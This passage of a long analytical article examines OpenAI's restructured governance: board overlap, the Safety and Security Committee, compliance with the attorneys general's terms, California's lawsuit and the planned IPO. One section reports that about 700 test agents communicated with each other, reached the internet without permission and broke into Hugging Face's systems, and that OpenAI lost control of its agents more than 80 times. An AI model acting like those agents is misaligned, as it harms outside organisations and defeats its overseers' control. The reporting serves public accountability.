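When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The attorneys general required a second nonprofit-only director within a year. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, the nonprofit had two such directors out of 11 by autumn 2026, so the other nine can outvote them.

OpenAI defends the board overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Whitmer agreed that such overlap is common within corporate families and can even help, because a director who makes a decision for the nonprofit does not then have to persuade a separate group at the PBC. But he would have preferred roughly the reverse arrangement, with about two shared directors and the rest independent.

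Hedley and Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, disagreed about how much the overlap matters. Hedley told Obsolete that it significantly undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire PBC directors, since the directors would mostly be firing themselves. Markov thought the directors' legal duty to the mission, which an attorney general can enforce, partly solved the problem. He had expected a worse outcome overall.

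Hedley has the better argument for ordinary decisions. An attorney general would have to show that directors had betrayed the mission by leaving themselves in place, and would usually hear only the directors' account of why they did. Markov's point matters more in extreme cases, such as a board ignoring a clear warning from its own safety staff.

If most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal to the PBC, the Class N stock that critics value as a check on the company may mainly protect those directors and the company's management from other shareholders. Not for Private Gain made this point in a footnote, citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025 to fend off Musk's takeover bid.

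The safeguards against divided loyalty are weak. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the PBC's own compliance officer helps provide it. Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who is. Lovely counted four of its eight members as plausibly not independent: Altman and three directors whose other businesses buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth. If he is right about all four, the board lacked an independent majority when the deal closed.

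Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, went further and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman in 2023 is at least evidence that it once tried, although the directors who fired him did not also have to answer to shareholders as members of a PBC board.

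### Whitmer's verdict

Not for Private Gain's update compared the outcome with both the old structure and the December 2024 plan. These are its findings on governance.

| | Old structure, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, including management | No | Only through safety decisions and the choice of directors |
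| Can the attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreements |
| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does OpenAI promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it? | Yes | Not by default | Yes |

Whitmer and his co-authors called the nonprofit's loss of exclusive control over AGI "poignant". Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market if that was best for humanity. Now the PBC can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's extended licence covers it too. Whitmer found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company outside OpenAI's control.

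He admitted that how much the nonprofit lost depends on what AGI turns out to be. If AGI transforms the world suddenly, whoever controls it will have enormous power, and that could now be a profit-seeking company. If it spreads gradually through the economy, there may be no single moment when the nonprofit would have needed to step in. Wiblin was less troubled by the change, partly because he expects governments to distribute the benefits through taxes.

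The promise in the table's last row comes from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI adopted years earlier. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Whitmer was pleasantly surprised that the attorneys general mentioned the Charter at all. But in California's memorandum, the PBC agrees only to publish the Charter. The promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, and according to Not for Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a competitor was safe enough to deserve its help.

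Whitmer compared the whole deal with three baselines. He thought it was clearly better than the December 2024 plan, and that one could reasonably argue it was better than the situation just before that plan. Compared with what OpenAI should have been, he called it "a bad deal". He took the second comparison seriously because of enforcement. The attorneys general had broader authority under the old structure, but a year earlier he could not tell whether they were using it. Now they have regular meetings and specific promises they can sue over. Jennings can also sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duty to the public.

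So a great deal depends on two elected officials. Whitmer assumed that political pressure had affected the negotiations, and Lovely thought it had largely decided them. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives discussed leaving California, although Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave. Either office would face the same pressure if it ever wanted to take OpenAI to court.

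Shareholders could sue too, and the mission-only rule gives them a clearer case than they would have against an ordinary PBC. While the company is private, they need to hold at least 2 percent of it to sue, a stake worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. If it goes public, the threshold falls to 2 percent or $2 million in shares, whichever is lower, so an IPO would let far more people try to enforce the rule.

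### Was the old control worth more?

One of Wiblin's listeners argued that the new structure might be an improvement, because the nonprofit's full control had been a fiction for years and people might take a smaller, agreed set of powers more seriously. Wiblin added that if the SSC did its job, OpenAI could end up under stricter safety constraints than some competitors, and that investors might never have accepted a nonprofit with exclusive control of AGI. Whitmer called this view "not crazy", but had seen little evidence that the old structure was holding OpenAI back.

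Lovely was also comparing the restructuring with the December 2024 plan when he called it a "relative win on governance." He thought the new checks were weaker than the nonprofit's old control, but OpenAI's scandals under that control made him doubt how much any corporate structure could achieve.

Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with the control rights. He accepted that the old arrangement could not have lasted after 2023. He thought the new terms would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits if OpenAI respected them in spirit. But he does not expect them to last. He calls the nonprofit's control "unnatural" because powerful people would gain by removing it and can keep trying until they succeed.

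The memorandum allows this kind of erosion. It has no end date, but OpenAI and California's attorney general can terminate it at any time by written agreement. A future attorney general friendlier to the company could release OpenAI from all its promises to the state. The PBC's certificate would still contain the mission-only rule, but the nonprofit's board would decide whether to keep that rule.

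## Has the nonprofit used its control since the deal?

In September 2026, Whitmer and four colleagues addressed this question in a Not For Private Gain report on OpenAI's first ten months under the restructuring agreements. They labeled each of 20 commitments. They had no access to OpenAI's internal records, so they relied on its announcements, press coverage and the transcript of Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. The suit went to trial that spring, but the restructuring still stood in September.

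| Label | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N stock; unchanged mission; published Charter; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the nonprofit's written approvals; the SSC's approval right; its chair's place outside the PBC board; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training for directors |
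| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule on safety; staff and resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority on the PBC's board |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the annual mission report |

OpenAI can keep four of the first five commitments by leaving things as they are. Only the SSC's power to halt releases required anyone to act. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that no sign of a breach was found. Nobody outside OpenAI and the two states knows, for instance, how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general. The three possible breaches are all directly relevant to whether anyone is exercising control.

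Critics disagree about one of the "compliant" labels. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain found the mission unchanged. The accusation rests on a Fortune article about OpenAI's mission statement, which changed six times in nine years and did lose the word "safely". But the mission in the restructuring agreements, which the attorneys general can enforce, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the Charter used that wording years before the deal. Not For Private Gain also looked only for changes since the restructuring.

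The annual report should fill some of the gaps in the public evidence. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in it what counts as a safety decision, when the SSC has used its powers and what staff the SSC has. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also caused a delay. He reported no pushback from the company.

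This is the best evidence so far that the nonprofit's control is real, and it answers Weissman's complaint that there was none. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why the SSC asked for the delays. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter had already chaired the committee for more than a year when the deal closed, so one or both delays may predate the powers they are supposed to demonstrate. The lack of pushback may mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or only that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

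Kolter seems to take a broad view of his job. Shortly after the deal, he said the committee's concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. OpenAI has not published its own definition of these issues.

OpenAI also hasn't updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets the risk thresholds for new models, to reflect the SSC's power under the deal to stop a deployment. The framework dates from April 2025, although OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI also meant to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before it had any such models. The framework still had no safeguards for that level in August 2026, when OpenAI judged that Astra, its next major model, might have critical hacking abilities.

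OpenAI then paused much of its work on Astra until it could move it to more secure systems, and promised to update the framework. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for the pause but objected that the company was improvising safeguards it should have written in advance. OpenAI released Astra in early September. TechCrunch reported that the SSC has the final say on such releases.

### Who does the overseeing?

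The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The people it had hired make grants or run its operations. The nonprofit can call on the PBC for staff, so if the SSC has none, the board most likely hasn't asked for any.

Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial suggests why. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The lack of research staff is reasonable, since nobody designed the nonprofit to do research. His statement about the PBC is more worrying, because he chairs both boards and left out the nonprofit's own safety committee. He was answering a narrow question in court, so his wording is only limited evidence,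 but the hiring is consistent with it.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the nonprofit's ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six also sat on the PBC's board of nine. Lovely had counted four of the PBC's eight directors when the deal closed, so the share whose independence is open to question rose from half to two-thirds.

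Documents from the Musk trial added to these concerns. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the deal, while Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. D'Angelo was on the SSC when Whitmer described it in late 2025.

Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September is evidence to the contrary. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC but is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so he counts as the second nonprofit-only director. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

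In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He said that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

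The appointment changes the SSC more than it changes the board. Nonprofit-only directors are still far outnumbered on the board, but they hold two of the SSC's five seats if its other members are the same as in 2025. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as the bare minimum and suspected a publicity move, because it came about six weeks before the deadline and in the middle of a scandal. The timing is suspicious, but OpenAI could have met the deadline by appointing someone far less likely to cause trouble.

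People in the AI safety community disagreed about whether Christiano should have accepted. In the forum discussion of his statement, one researcher with past ties to OpenAI argued that working with the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. That researcher also resigned from Constellation, a group of safety researchers that includes Christiano. Another commenter thought it was reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice to join powerful institutions, as long as others stayed independent.

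A more specific worry was that Christiano might not speak up if the SSC failed. He had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which barred departing employees from disparaging the company, and had not publicly mentioned it. When commenters asked, he confirmed this, explained at length, and said he owned no OpenAI shares. The critic who had pressed him found the reply reasonable.

### What did the SSC know about the Hugging Face attack?

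In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI took roughly a week to realize that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After an outage in early July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing within days. It was not running its software for monitoring the agents' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

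These were all decisions about safety and security, so Not For Private Gain labeled the mission-only rule potentially breached. The evidence for a breach is indirect, because the rule binds directors, and engineers and security staff seem to have made most of these decisions. An attorney general would probably have to show that the directors put profit first or knowingly let their staff do so, and carelessness alone would not prove that.

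What the SSC knew before the attack is still unknown. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on the new security controls. The company's longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, doesn't mention the committee. It promises clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, but gives the SSC no part in either decision. TechCrunch reported that, as of early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents.

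The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the SSC's best-known power, halting releases, would not have helped. One commenter on Christiano's statement similarly argued that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally. The SSC also has an approval right over safety decisions, but OpenAI still hasn't published the contract that contains it, so it's unclear whether the right covers internal tests. If it does, the SSC could have stopped the tests or insisted on monitoring them, but if it doesn't, the nonprofit has no direct say over some of OpenAI's most dangerous work.

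Since July, OpenAI has isolated its test systems more strictly and begun to require monitoring of all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved in the attack, use tools. When the monitors raise a severe alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also held back its largest training run until 28 August. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that these reforms are voluntary. The SSC can require safety measures, so it could make the reforms compulsory, but OpenAI has not announced that the SSC has done so.

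OpenAI is also letting outside organizations examine its models and safeguards. On 12 September Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

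Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment, but he praised the choice of partners and was glad that OpenAI was running it voluntarily. He hoped it would lead OpenAI to meet the full commitment. The assessors could partly make up for the SSC's lack of staff if they reported directly to the committee.

The SSC also depends on employees willing to bring it bad news. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in October, a week after OpenAI fired all three from its safety and alignment staff. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, and they denied being the source of a leak to The Information. This is their side of a dispute, but if the fear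 they describe is real, the committee will hear about fewer problems, and its part-time directors are poorly placed to find problems on their own.

### The attorneys general respond

Both states that had approved the deal opened investigations. Bracy and Aguilar wrote on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, that the California attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation in reply to their public records request. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served a subpoena.

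California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it, and that this resulted from a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

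The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not the restructuring agreements. Those laws apply to businesses generally, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against an AI company that had never been a charity. The lawsuit is good evidence that the state is willing to confront OpenAI, which was in doubt when the deal closed, but weaker evidence that the agreements are working. If Bonta proves that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, that would also be strong evidence that the mission-only rule has failed.

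The complaint names the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company, which is awkward for anyone who sees the nonprofit as an independent check. Its introduction treats the two organizations as one, calling them "OpenAI". If the state wins, the nonprofit could have to pay penalties for the conduct of the company it was supposed to restrain.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. If Bonta's account is accurate, OpenAI resisted even subpoenas, although Whitmer had thought it would find it hard to turn the attorneys general away.

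OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He has a point about the other labs, since Not For Private Gain noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organizations' systems, though it judged OpenAI's case the most serious.

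### Will the nonprofit's rights survive a share offering?

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a public offering, and its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that, after the offering, the nonprofit would keep its Class N rights and the SSC would keep its contractual ones. Neither point is settled. The Class N rights are in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so they should continue unless someone amends it. It is harder to tell whether the SSC's approval right would continue, because the contract is secret and could end that right when the company goes public.

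Bracy and Aguilar's coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, to make OpenAI disclose these governance risks. They pointed out that no charity of this kind had ever taken public a company it controlled. Their argument is aimed at investors, who may not realize that the controlling shareholder, the nonprofit, has a legal duty to put its mission ahead of the share price. New shareholders who know this may well press OpenAI to weaken the nonprofit's control.

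Selling new shares also reduces the nonprofit's voting power. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26 percent to 22.3 percent. Shareholders who wanted to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes would still need about 86 percent of the remaining shares, down from 90 percent.

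A formal change to the Class N rights would be a much greater threat. The nonprofit would have to approve it, but nine of the 11 directors who would vote also sit on the board of the company going public.
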